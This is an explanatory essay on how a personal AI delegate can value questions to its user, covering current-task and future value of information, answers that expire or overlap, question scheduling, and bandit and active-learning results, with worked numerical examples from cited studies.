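# The long-run value of a delegate's questions for improving its model of the user

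## What a personal delegate learns when it asks its user

A personal AI delegate makes decisions for one user across many tasks, such as booking, buying, replying and scheduling. It works from a user model, which is its stored beliefs about what the user prefers, permits and dislikes. This model always has gaps. The delegate can fill a gap by asking the user, which takes some of their attention immediately but improves both the current decision and the user model for later tasks. The value of the better model depends mostly on how often the answer will be useful again.

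Suppose a delegate books travel and answers invitations for a woman who flies about twenty times a year. Commercial agents already do similar work. For example, Booking.com's agent Lola can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, 2026). Her delegate can finish every task without asking her anything. It can pick a flight that fits her calendar, or decline a dinner because she usually declines dinners on that day. If it does ask, it stores her answer. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies web agents that can also finish their tasks without asking and that store any answers they get.

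A delegate that asks whether its user wants to go to this Thursday's dinner learns little about what she will want next month. Standing preferences, such as always wanting an aisle seat, apply across tasks. The distinction is blurry, and Wang and colleagues use a middle category of "semi-stable" attributes in their benchmark. A nightly hotel budget probably belongs there, since it may last only until she changes jobs.

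The horizon is the number of future decisions counted when measuring a question's benefit. It hardly matters for the question about the Thursday dinner, but for the one about the aisle seat, a one-year horizon includes about twenty flights.

Against the benefit stands the asking cost, which is the effort, interruption and annoyance that a question causes the user. It has to be in the same units as the gain, or there is no way to subtract one from the other. People differ a lot in how much questions bother them, and a delegate has to learn this about its own user, but for now the cost can be a fixed number. (Wang and colleagues add a separate charge for privacy, because an answer also discloses something personal.)

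### The user model as a probability distribution

The delegate rarely knows a preference for certain, but it can assign a probability to each possibility, say 60% that its user likes early flights and 40% that she likes late ones. When she answers a question, the delegate updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each one by the chance that she would have given this answer if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If she always answers accurately, "early" raises the 60% to 100%, but if she hurries and is wrong one time in five, "early" raises it only to about 86%.

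Real preferences have several dimensions. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a flight-recommendation task in which a simulated user weighs departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each of the four weights takes one of five values from −1 to 1, so there are up to 625 possible users. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights, sees which one the user wanted, and updates its probabilities across all the possible users.

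A user's answer can also be evidence about preferences the delegate didn't ask about. The method in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) learns how preferences correlate across a population of users, then updates its beliefs about all of one user's preferences after each reply. If people who want aisle seats also tend to want short layovers, an answer about seats is weak evidence about layovers.

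Language models do not necessarily update this way on their own. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma-2 9B's recommendations on the flight task with those of an ideal Bayesian assistant. The unmodified model agreed with the ideal assistant about one time in three, the rate expected by chance. A version trained on users' true choices agreed 69% of the time, and a version trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its wrong guesses, agreed 84% of the time. Gemma-2 9B is a small model from 2024, so the near-chance figure is a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. Still, the gap between the two trained versions suggests that knowing what users chose is a different skill from knowing how sure to be about it, and a delegate needs the second skill to decide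 whether to ask.

### Current-task value of information

Ronald Howard's 1966 paper "Information Value Theory" is the classic treatment of what an answer is worth. In its example, a building contractor about to submit a sealed bid could pay a spy to learn the lowest competing bid. The most the contractor should pay is the expected profit from bidding with that knowledge minus the expected profit from bidding without it. Information that would not change the bid is therefore worth nothing.

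For a delegate, the calculation goes as follows. Work out the expected value of each available action under the present user model, and note the best. Then, for each answer the user might give, update the user model and find the best action under the updated one. Average those best values, weighting each by the probability of its answer. The rise from the first number to this average is the current-task value of information, the expected gain an answer brings to the decision at hand. Subtracting the asking cost gives the net value of a question *q*:

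net VoI(*q*) = (expected value of the best action after the answer) − (value of the best action now) − (asking cost)

The delegate should ask if the net value is above zero.

Suppose two flights suit the woman's meeting, one at 7:00 and one at 11:00, and the delegate thinks there is a 60% chance that she likes early starts. The numbers below are what each flight would be worth to her in dollars.

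| | She likes early starts (60%) | She likes late starts (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 flight | 50 | 10 | 34 |
| 11:00 flight | 20 | 40 | 28 |

Without asking, the delegate books the 7:00 flight, which is worth 34 on average. With an accurate answer, it books the 7:00 flight if the user is an early riser and the 11:00 flight otherwise, which is worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 46 on average, a gain of 12. If the interruption reduces that gain by 5, the net value of asking is 7, so the delegate should ask.

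Small changes to the case reverse the decision or nearly do. With the hurried user who misspeaks one time in five, the expected value after the answer drops to 40, so the answer is worth 6, barely more than the cost of asking. If the delegate had started out 90% sure that she likes early starts, even a perfectly accurate answer would be worth only 3, less than the cost, and it should book without asking. If the 11:00 flight had sold out, the question would have no value for this booking, however uncertain the delegate was about her mornings, because there would be no choice to make.

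So the calculation rewards answers that change the action, not those that only reduce uncertainty. Models seem to have trouble making this distinction without help. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 planning tasks in which an operator knows facts missing from the records, and used an optimisation program to work out which facts change the best plan. Many of these facts are paired with another that sounds just as important but does not change the plan. In one task with two vehicles, learning that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 changes the routes, while learning that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 does not. Four frontier models, talking to a simulated operator, were only slightly more likely to uncover the facts that mattered (39–52%) than those that did not (32–41%).

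### The calculation with language models

Howard's contractor could write down every probability. A delegate has to get them from somewhere, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, get them from the language model itself. Their algorithm repeats a short loop:

1. Prompt the model for a probability distribution over what the user might want.
2. Generate a small set of candidate questions, each with a closed set of answers (yes/no or multiple choice).
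3. For each question, simulate the possible replies and estimate how likely each one is.
4. Feed each simulated reply back to the model, have it re-estimate the distribution, and compute the value of the best action under the new estimate.
5. Average over the replies, then subtract the present best value and the asking cost.
6. If the best question has a positive net value, ask it, update on the real reply and start again. Otherwise act.

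In the fourth step, the model updates its beliefs using its own judgement, without an explicit formula to check the update. The method needs no extra training and no confidence threshold.

Dong and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash on guessing an animal, diagnosing a patient, recommending a flight and shopping from a vague request. The rival policies were to ask nothing, to ask a fixed number of questions, to let the model ask when it felt unsure, and to ask until its stated confidence passed a threshold. The flight task is a version of the one from Qiu and colleagues, with eight features per flight: the agent sees five past choices, may ask questions, and then picks one of three new flights. With GPT-4.1 and an asking cost of 0.01 per question, the results were these:

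| Policy | Questions asked | Reward | Reward minus asking costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Ask when the model feels unsure | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Best confidence threshold | 1.09 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Always ask four questions | 4 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Value of information | 1.49 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The method did as well with an average of one and a half questions as a fixed schedule did with four. It also adjusts to the stakes, which a confidence threshold cannot do. In one example, it played two games, guessing an animal and diagnosing a patient. Each question carried the same penalty in both, but a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal. The method stopped asking about the animal at 55% confidence, but it kept questioning the patient past the point where a 90% threshold would have stopped and chosen the wrong disease.

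Across all tasks and costs, Dong and colleagues count 18 of 20 conditions in which their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rival. That count has to be fairly relaxed about what a match is. On the combined animal and medical task with GPT-4.1, a fixed schedule of 20 questions per animal and 10 per patient scored 14.40, against 14.14 for the method. With Gemini the method was ahead at costs of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, by as much as 1.36 points, and behind at 0.10 and 0.20. (Two tables in the paper give different scores for the same Gemini setting, 8.64 and 7.38 at the lowest cost, so the exact margins are shaky. The method leads in both.)

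The most informative loss came at the highest question cost, where the method scored −0.96 and never asking scored 0. An agent with accurate probabilities should not, on average, do worse than one that never asks, because it asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. So the model must have been overestimating the benefit of its questions. In the flight task, GPT-4.1 seems to have underestimated it, since at a true cost of 0.05 the agent would have scored higher if it had used a cost of 0.01 in its calculations (0.28 against 0.25). The formula depends on accurate probabilities, and Dong and colleagues found the models' confidence reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases. They also used preset actions and questions, and assumed that the tenth question annoys a user as much as the first, which seems unlikely.

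A travel delegate can also learn when the user looks at a booking and objects, which this set-up ignores. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes such corrections in the calculation, so the agent compares asking first with acting first and being corrected. In a test with ambiguous factual questions, this agent needed fewer questions and corrections in total once the simulated user could correct it, while the other methods needed more. On household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. The delegate of the woman in the example would therefore ask fewer questions before making a refundable booking that she will check anyway, and more before buying a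 ticket that nobody can change.

### What stays in the user model afterwards

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their own estimate "tractable but myopic" because it looks only one step ahead within a task. It is even more myopic across tasks. Every version of the calculation so far stops once the delegate has made the booking, although the user's answer could still help the delegate in later tasks.

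Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a hotel booking. The user's aeroplane seat preference does not affect the booking, so learning it has no value for the current task and the agent does not ask, even though the answer would help with every later flight. They note that Howard's formulation measures the value of information for a single decision problem, which was enough for the contractor because the spy's report was useful for only one auction. The theory allows later decisions to be counted, but whoever applies it has to include them.

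A question to the user can therefore improve both the present decision and later ones. The formula above counts only the first benefit. The second, the question's future value, is the expected gain across all later decisions in which the delegate reuses the answer to predict her choices better. A delegate that leaves out future value can go a long time without learning a preference. The delegate that was 90% sure about early starts skipped a question because its benefit to that decision, 3, was less than the burden of asking, 5. If nothing else changes its user model, it will skip the question on each later trip for the same reason, although one answer would have served them all. Adding up those later gains requires a separate calculation.

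In machine learning, exploration means giving something up now to choose better later. It is usually studied through the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the one it took. A delegate that books its user a new hotel in Lyon on each visit learns how she liked that hotel and nothing about the others. In active learning, the learner chooses which cases to have labeled, and each label takes effort to get, as when the delegate picks three of last year's invitations and asks which of them she would have accepted. Both kinds of learning burden the user, the first with some bad nights and the second with demands on her attention.

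## Valuing a question over all the decisions its answer will serve

For the delegate that is 90% sure about early starts, an answer worth 3 on one booking did not justify a penalty of 5 for asking. If the answer is worth 3 on each of the woman's twenty flights this year, it is worth 60 in total, and the penalty is still 5. The simplest way to estimate a question's future value is therefore to multiply the gain per decision by the number of decisions that reuse the answer. Both numbers are hard to get, because the delegate has to estimate the gain before it knows the answer and guess how long the answer will stay useful.

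### BusyBody and the value of probing

In 2007, Kapoor and Horvitz, in *Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling*, valued questions by all the later decisions their answers would serve. They applied this calculation to BusyBody, a Microsoft Research program that learned how disruptive an interruption would be to its user at any given moment. BusyBody logged typing, open windows, calendar entries and the sound of conversation, and occasionally asked the user in a pop-up whether they were busy. An alert system used the resulting model to decide which incoming messages to deliver immediately and which to hold back. Each pop-up interrupted the user, but the answer could improve how the system handled every later message.

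The net value of one such question is its "value of probing":

VOP_k = k · (EVS_new − EVS) − C_probe

EVS is the expected value of the system per alert, meaning how much better off the user is on average than if every message came straight through. EVS_new is the same average after the model has learned from one more answer. The horizon, k, is counted in future alerts, and C_probe is the cost of asking. BusyBody asks a question when the result is zero or more. The user can set k, for instance to cover the next two weeks, and a larger k leads to more questions early on.

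EVS_new depends on an answer that nobody has given yet, so the program tries out each possibility:

1. Assume the user will answer "busy". Add the present moment to the training cases with that label, retrain the model, and compute the average value per alert over known and recent cases.
2. Do the same for "not busy".
3. Average the two results, weighting each by the probability that the present model gives to that answer.

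The asking cost must also be averaged over the possible answers, because a pop-up bothers a busy user more. Suppose the system is now worth 2.00 per alert, and retraining would raise that to 2.10 if the answer is "busy" and 2.06 if it is "not busy". If both answers are equally likely, the expected gain is 0.08 per alert. If the asking cost is 8 when the user is busy and 1 otherwise, it averages 4.5. With 50 alerts to come, the question is worth 50 × 0.08 − 4.5 = −0.5, so BusyBody does not ask it. With 100 alerts to come, the question is worth 3.5, so BusyBody asks it.

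One weakness is that the probabilities in the third step come from the model the question is supposed to improve. A model that is confidently wrong assigns a low probability to the answer that would correct it, so it may undervalue the question. The formula also assumes that future alerts will resemble recent ones.

Kapoor and Horvitz tested the method on two weeks of recorded activity from each of two colleagues, a program manager and a developer. They replayed the recordings and let each policy choose which recorded answers to "ask" for. They treated all alerts as non-urgent and set k to the length of the whole recording. The version with a buffer also used recent moments without an answer to estimate the gain.

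| Policy | Manager: questions | Manager: accuracy | Manager: net utility | Developer: questions | Developer: accuracy | Developer: net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of probing, with buffer | 6 | 67.9% | +100 | 3 | 92.3% | +66 |
| Value of probing, no buffer | 12 | 63.0% | +42 | 3 | 84.6% | +59 |
| Ask when most uncertain | 88 | 66.7% | −371 | 24 | 80.8% | −79 |
| Ask at random half the time | 169 | 59.3% | −812 | 36 | 69.2% | −200 |

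The test was tiny. The percentages fit about 81 held-out moments for the manager and 26 for the developer. If those counts are right, the best policy classified 55 of the manager's moments correctly and the uncertainty policy 54. So the gap of 471 in net utility probably comes mostly from sparing the manager 82 interruptions, and hardly at all from better predictions. Still, the choice of moments seems to have mattered, because accuracy was only 59% for the manager and 50% for the developer when Kapoor and Horvitz drew the same small numbers of answers at random.

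The low question counts also depended on the classifier and the costs assigned to errors and questions. Kapoor and Horvitz's *On Discarding, Caching, and Recalling Samples in Active Learning*, also from 2007, used data from the same two people with a simpler classifier and different costs. Under the same rule, the plain value of probing, the manager received 109 questions and the developer 39.

### Prospective Personalization Value

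BusyBody made one kind of decision, so multiplying by k was enough. A personal delegate books flights, hotels and dinners, and an answer about aisle seats helps with only some of these. Wang and colleagues therefore add up the gains task by task. Their Prospective Personalization Value (PPV) of a missing preference *m* is

PPV(*m*) = (expected gain from knowing *m*, summed over all future tasks up to the horizon) − (cost of asking once)

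The gain on a task is how much better the delegate's choice would suit the user if the delegate knew *m*. It is zero on any task where *m* makes no difference. The sum starts with the next task and leaves out the present one, because Wang and colleagues treat questions about the task at hand as a separate matter. A delegate whose question helps with both should add the two gains and subtract the cost only once:

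total net value = (current-task value of information) + (future value) − (asking cost)

Some preferences are worth asking about only because the answer will be used many times. Wang and colleagues call a preference amortization-dependent if its gain on each task is below the cost of asking but its total gain is above it. (To amortize a cost is to spread it over many uses.) In their example, asking about a seat preference costs 0.15, and knowing it improves each flight booking by 0.05, on a scale where a task is worth at most 1. Three bookings recover the cost, a fourth puts the user 0.05 ahead, and twenty put her 0.85 ahead.

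A delegate that values only the current task will never ask this question, just as it never asks about early starts. This is the first part of Wang and colleagues' Proposition 1. On each flight, the delegate compares a gain of 0.05 with a cost of 0.15, and nothing carries over to the next flight, so it never asks, whether she flies four times or four hundred. The same holds if the gain varies between flights, as long as it always stays below the cost.

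The proof is simple, but its condition can fail when the agent gets answers to other questions. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulations, asking about favourite cuisines carried a penalty of 0.075, and the answer was worth at most 0.070 on any task, so an agent using the current-task rule should not have asked. Then the agent learned how far the user would travel to a restaurant. This changed which restaurants were viable options and raised the value of the cuisine answer to 0.095 on one dining task, so the agent asked.

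If the answer brings the same gain *g* on every relevant task and asking causes a loss *C*, the question is worth asking when the expected number of relevant tasks is greater than *C*/*g*, here 3. Only the expected number matters, so a user with an even chance of flying ten times or not at all counts as flying five times, which is enough.

### Answers that expire

So far, an answer has lasted forever. In practice the woman may change her mind about seats, or her delegate may lose the stored answer in a software update. A simple way to include this is a probability ρ that an answer which was valid and in use on one occasion is still valid and in use on the next. The answer then serves the first later occasion with probability ρ, the second with probability ρ², the third with probability ρ³, and so on. Over an unlimited horizon, the expected number of uses is ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + … = ρ/(1 − ρ), and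 the future value is

*g*ρ/(1 − ρ)

For the seat question, with a gain of 0.05 per use and a cost of 0.15, the results are these:

| ρ | Expected number of uses | Future value | Future value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 0.117 | −0.033 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.150 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.450 | 0.300 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.950 | 0.800 |

The question breaks even at ρ = *C*/(*C* + *g*) = 0.75. At 0.7 it loses money however long the user keeps her delegate. The value is very sensitive to ρ near the top of the range, more than doubling as ρ goes from 0.90 to 0.95. It would take a lot of data to tell those two apart for a single user, so a delegate's estimate of future value for a long-lived preference will be rough. The decision to ask is less sensitive, since 0.90 and 0.95 are both far above break-even.

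A shorter horizon matters more when answers go out of date. The user comes out ahead on the fourth occasion if ρ is 1, but not until the seventh if ρ is 0.8.

A delegate may also store an answer but fail to apply it on one occasion, then apply it on the next. Such lapses lower *g* but don't change ρ. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they happen in a benchmark where agents can ask about a user's standing preferences during everyday tasks and need them in later ones. Four models learned a meaningful number of preferences by asking unprompted, and they acted correctly on 78–100% of those when a later task called for them. If the delegate applies the seat answer correctly 80% of the time, the answer is worth 0.04 per flight instead of 0.05, and at ρ = 0.9 its future value falls from 0.45 to 0.36.

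The formula is also too optimistic because it treats an expired answer as worth nothing. A delegate that keeps booking aisle seats for someone who now wants the window does worse than one that never asked, so it needs a way to detect outdated answers. *On Discarding, Caching, and Recalling Samples in Active Learning* describes a program that estimates the cost of the errors it would make on recent cases with and without each stored answer. The program sets an answer aside if it would do better without it, and brings it back if circumstances change again. In the replayed recordings, this method cut the manager's questions from 109 to 35 and the developer's from 39 to 12. Accuracy rose by two percentage points for the manager and fell by three for the developer.

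In a later field study, *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models* (2008), Kapoor and Horvitz gave four versions of BusyBody to colleagues for two weeks and analysed data from 37 of them. The version that asked at random asked 21 questions a day, and the one that used the plain value of probing asked 16, but the difference was not statistically significant with nine people in each group. The version that could also set answers aside asked fewer than 5 a day, and almost none in the second week. Its predictions were 70% accurate, compared with 71% for the plain version and 66% for random asking. Most of the reduction in questions therefore seems to have come from handling stale answers well. But the study's horizon was only half an hour, so it is weak evidence about the value of answers over months.

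### Answers that overlap

Adding up future gains separately for each question overstates their combined value when the answers give the delegate some of the same information. Wang and colleagues mention cabin class and seat preference. Suppose two such answers are worth 0.20 each alone but only 0.25 together, and asking each question subtracts 0.15. Valued separately, each question appears to add a net 0.05, so the delegate asks both. Asking both actually loses 0.05, so the delegate should ask only one.

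Economists and computer scientists call such answers informational substitutes because each is worth less once the other is known. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) illustrates the extreme case with two experts who hold the same information, so the second adds nothing to the first. Answers are informational complements when each is worth more once the other is known. For example, seeing one coin doesn't help you tell whether two coins landed the same way up unless you also see the other. The answers about restaurant distance and cuisine were partly complements, since the first made the second more valuable.

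A delegate can't always sort its questions into substitutes and complements in advance. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) constructs two signals that each have two parts. The first parts duplicate each other, and the second parts are useful only in combination. Whether the signals behave as substitutes or complements depends on which part matters more to the decision. So the same two answers could overlap when a delegate books a hotel and reinforce each other when it plans a conference trip.

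Recomputing the value of every remaining question after each answer, as Wang and colleagues propose, handles substitutes. In the example with 0.20 and 0.25, the second question is worth only 0.05 once the delegate has the first answer, so the delegate drops it. Recomputing helps less with complements, because the delegate has to ask the first question before it finds out that the second has become worthwhile.

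### Waiting until the answer matters

If the seat preference only matters for flights, the delegate could wait to ask about it until the user next books one, even if it counts future tasks when valuing the question. Wang and colleagues separate the choice of which tasks to count from the choice of when to ask. At the next flight booking, the delegate will ask if it counts later flights, but not if it values the answer only for that booking.

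Waiting avoids an unnecessary question if the woman never takes a flight. Suppose she is equally likely to take ten flights or none. Asking now, during a hotel booking, is worth (0.50 / 2) − 0.15 = 0.10, because the 0.15 burden of asking is certain. Waiting for the first flight is worth (0.50 − 0.15) / 2 = 0.175, because she answers the question only if it matters.

*When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) analyzes this kind of choice in general by comparing the expected gain from seeing the next piece of information before choosing with the loss from acting later. If the loss is no greater than the gain, the decision-maker can safely put off an action that will still be available and first consider options about to expire.

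The experiments give some support to waiting. Wang and colleagues computed the best possible schedule of questions with an oracle, a reference policy given the user's hidden answers and the actual future tasks. The oracle never asked about an amortization-dependent preference before the first task that used it. Because the oracle was set to delay whenever two schedules were equally good, this shows only that waiting never did worse.

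One reason to ask earlier is a limit on questions per conversation. In one simulated case, a dining task required knowing how far the user would travel and their budget for the meal. Asking about both would have used 0.6 (0.2 for distance and 0.4 for budget), which was over the limit of 0.5 per task, so the oracle asked about distance one task earlier.

The second is that the user may not be there. A delegate is most useful when it acts while its user is asleep or in a meeting, and in the benchmark of Wu and colleagues the user is always offline when the answer matters. Suppose the woman is reachable at her first flight booking with probability *r*, and that if she isn't, the delegate never learns the answer. Waiting is then worth 0.175*r*, while asking now is worth 0.10, so asking now is better if *r* is below about 57%. I think this is the most important consideration for real delegates,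 and it matters more as users hand over more tasks.

The delegate also has to decide when to check old answers again. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025) analyses beliefs about something that changes over time. Its optimal policies include periods when the decision-maker gathers no information and lets the belief drift until it reaches a threshold. A delegate that learned a user's seat preference two years ago could likewise wait to ask again until the chance that it has changed is large enough to justify the question.

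### Planning a sequence of questions

Every calculation above, like the one-step estimate of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, values one question at a time, so it misses the value of questions that are useful only in combination with later ones.

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives the standard way to plan ahead. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of step-by-step choice in which the chooser cannot see the true state of the world and has to act on clues. Here the hidden state is what the user wants. The system can ask a question, which has a cost and yields a possibly mistaken answer, or it can make a decision, which ends the process and brings a reward that depends on the user's true preferences. At each step it holds a belief, a probability distribution over everything the user might want. Apart from a discount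 for delay, the value of a belief is the larger of two numbers:

- the expected value of the best decision now
- for the best available question, the expected value of the belief after the answer, minus the asking cost

The second number depends on the value of a belief, which may itself include the value of further questions. A first question therefore gets credit for the good second question it makes possible.

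Boutilier's example shows the difference. Six possible outcomes form a ring, and the user loves two neighbouring ones (worth about 0.95 each) and dislikes the other four (about 0.05 each). The system doesn't know which two the user loves. It can choose among six risky decisions, each of which produces one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, and one safe decision worth about 0.75. If the system asks no questions, a risky decision is worth about 0.35, so the safe one is best.

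If the system asks about one outcome and learns that the user loves it, two pairs remain possible. The best risky decision yields 0.95 if it matches the right pair and 0.50 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.725, which is still less than the safe option's 0.75. If the user dislikes the outcome, the risky decisions look even worse. No single answer changes the decision, so a system that looks only one question ahead values every question at zero and takes the safe option. But two or three accurate answers always identify the pair and raise the result to 0.95. With Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, they subtract at most 0.06 from a gain of 0.20.

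Computing such plans is hard because the system needs a value for every belief it might hold. Preferences over twenty outcomes are a point in a twenty-dimensional space, a belief is a distribution over that space, and there are infinitely many beliefs. The possible questions also form a continuum, because Boutilier's system asks whether the user would prefer an outcome to a gamble with some chosen probability of the best result. Boutilier approximated the values with a quadratic function. On a 2002 desktop computer, computing the approximation took over three hours for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, and the reported times for one with twenty outcomes and thirty decisions add up to about 38 hours. The system could then choose each question in a fraction of a second, but it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because the approximation was loose.

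Faster computers can only partly overcome the difficulty of choosing the best set of observations. In *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin (2014) found efficient exact methods for variables that form a chain, such as readings from one sensor over time. For slightly richer tree-like structures, they proved that the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is much harder than NP-complete problems. The usual shortcut is to choose one observation at a time, but in general this doesn't guarantee a good set.

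A delegate's problem is larger than Boutilier's, because its decisions don't end the process and its user's preferences can change. Wang and colleagues could compute exact schedules for their oracle only because it had access to the answers and the future tasks. Even then, with at most twelve preferences per user, the calculation covered as many as 77,364 states. Their practical method picks one question at a time. In a case like the ring, a longer horizon doesn't fix this shortcut, because if each answer on its own is worth zero for one decision, it is also worth zero for twenty. The delegate therefore keeps choosing the safe option.

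## Questions as exploration in bandit and active-learning theory

Planning a whole sequence of questions takes too much computation for a delegate with many preferences to learn, so it needs simpler rules. It can draw these from bandit theory, which helps more with deciding how often to ask, and from active learning, which helps more with deciding what to ask.

Bandit theorists judge a learner by its regret, which is how much less total reward it earns than if it had always taken the best option. They mostly study how regret grows with the number of decisions, *T*. If regret grows more slowly than *T*, the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero.

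### What the delegate would find out anyway

Suppose only one of four hotels in Lyon suits the woman, her delegate has no idea which, and each stay in a wrong hotel counts as a loss of 1. She will visit twenty times, and she could name the right hotel if her delegate asked. The value of asking depends on what the delegate would observe if it didn't ask.

| What the delegate sees without asking | Expected loss over 20 visits | Gain from asking, this visit | Gain from asking, later visits |
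|---|---|---|---|
| Which hotel she wanted, whatever it booked | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Only whether she liked the hotel it booked | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Nothing | 15 | 0.75 | 14.25 |

Under full feedback, the delegate always learns her wish afterwards, so it can be wrong only on the first visit, and a question has no exploration value. Under bandit feedback, it sees only her reaction to the hotel it booked, so it tries hotels until one suits her, with an average of one and a half bad stays. If it sees nothing unless it asks, it has a 75% chance of being wrong on every visit, and one answer removes that risk.

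With two hundred visits instead of twenty, the gain on later visits would still be 0 and 0.75 in the top two rows, but 149.25 in the bottom one. So multiplying the gain per decision by the number of decisions, as in the early-flights example, gives the right future value only if the delegate would learn nothing without asking. If it also learns from the user's reactions, the multiplication overstates that value.

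Most delegates get more feedback on some decisions than on others. A user will probably complain about a bad hotel, so hotel bookings give the delegate something close to bandit feedback. But if the delegate declines a dinner she would have enjoyed, she may never notice, and the delegate can't tell her silence from approval. Other things being equal, questions about invitations are therefore worth more than questions about hotels.

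A question can help with the decision at hand even under full feedback, where the learner sees after each round how every option would have turned out. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024) analysed a learner that may ask which option is best in the current round before acting, up to *k* times over *T* rounds. With full feedback, its regret falls from about √*T* to about *T*/*k* once *k* exceeds √*T*. Ignoring constant factors, 1,000 questions over 10,000 rounds would cut regret from 100 to 10. The gain comes from the rounds in which the learner asks, not from exploration, because it would have seen the same information at the end of the round. Regret here compares the learner with the best single option for all rounds, and a learner that knows the best option for a particular round can beat that standard.

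### Trying an option and asking about it

The two best-known rules for bandit problems explore by acting. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, scores each option by adding a margin for uncertainty to its average result so far, and picks the option with the highest score. The margin shrinks as results accumulate. For example, the woman might have rated one hotel 7 out of 10 on average over eight stays, and another hotel 6 after a single stay. If the margin is 2 divided by the square root of the number of stays, the first hotel scores 7.7 and the second scores 8, so the delegate books the second.

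In Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, the delegate draws one possible user at random from its user model and does whatever would be best for that user. If it estimates a 60% chance that its actual user likes early flights, it books the 7:00 flight on about 60% of trips until her reactions change that estimate.

Either way, the woman has to live with the experiment. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, note that exploration burdens the current user while most of the benefit goes to later users. With a personal delegate, the same person has the bad night and the better bookings afterwards, so fairness is less of an issue. But a website can spread its experiments over a huge number of visitors, and she has only twenty visits. (A delegate that never explores isn't safe either, since it can settle on a poor option for good.)

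A question can reveal how much the user would like a hotel before she stays there. In theory this is a large advantage. *Online Learning and Bandits with Queried Hints* (Bhaskara, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that can find out before each choice which of two options will turn out better that time. In the ordinary bandit problem with *n* options and *T* rounds, no learner can keep its worst-case regret below the order of √(*nT*). With the comparisons, a learner can keep it to the order of *n*² log *T*.

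With five hotels, and ignoring constants, the woman's delegate would have to make about 11,000 decisions before *n*² log *T* became the smaller of the two expressions. The model also lets the learner ask before every choice without penalty, and it assumes that whoever answers knows how each option will turn out. The woman can only guess about a hotel she has never seen, so her delegate may learn something from her stay there that she couldn't have told it. Wrong answers need not ruin the method, though, since Bhaskara and colleagues showed that in a related problem the regret bound grows only with the square root of the number of wrong answers.

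A delegate needs a separate rule for deciding when to ask, because UCB and Thompson sampling can't make that decision. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, using an agent that sees the result of an action only if it accepts a fixed penalty. Whatever the user's tastes, booking a hotel and asking her opinion of it is worse, by exactly that penalty, than booking the same hotel without asking. UCB chooses the action that might turn out best, so it never chooses to ask. Thompson sampling doesn't either, because it samples one possible set of tastes and acts as if they were certain, which makes asking a waste.

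### Paying for every answer

In label-efficient prediction, a forecaster guesses the next item in a sequence and sees the truth only if it asks. In *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005) determined the best possible regret when the number of questions is limited. Russo and colleagues state that this regret is of the order *T*/√*k* for *k* questions over *T* rounds, so the forecaster has to ask four times as often to halve it.

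Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also proved that the average regret per decision can fall to zero even if the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of *T*. A delegate following such a schedule would ask about 7 questions in the first thousand decisions and 14 in the first million. But it could improve too slowly to be worth keeping. With 14 questions, the *T*/√*k* rate allows an average loss of about 0.27 per decision after a million decisions, on a scale where the worst error has a loss of 1.

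The limit on questions can be replaced by a price.

 A learner that asks *n* times at a cost of *c* each loses about *cn* in asking costs and *TK*/√*n* in wrong decisions, where *K* describes how quickly it learns. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, show that this total is smallest at

*n* = (*TK*/2*c*)^(2/3)

Their simplest algorithm asks at each of the first *n* decisions and never again. With *K* = 1 and an asking cost of 0.5, the schedule looks like this:

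| Decisions | Questions | Share of decisions with a question | Bound on loss per decision, including asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.15 |
| 8,000 | 400 | 5% | 0.075 |
| 64,000 | 1,600 | 2.5% | 0.0375 |

If the number of decisions *T* grows eightfold, it is worth asking four times as many questions, so the delegate asks more in total but on a smaller share of decisions. Doubling the asking cost *c* cuts the number of questions by about 37%. The total loss grows as *c*^(1/3)*T*^(2/3), and Tucker and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on that rate in the worst case.

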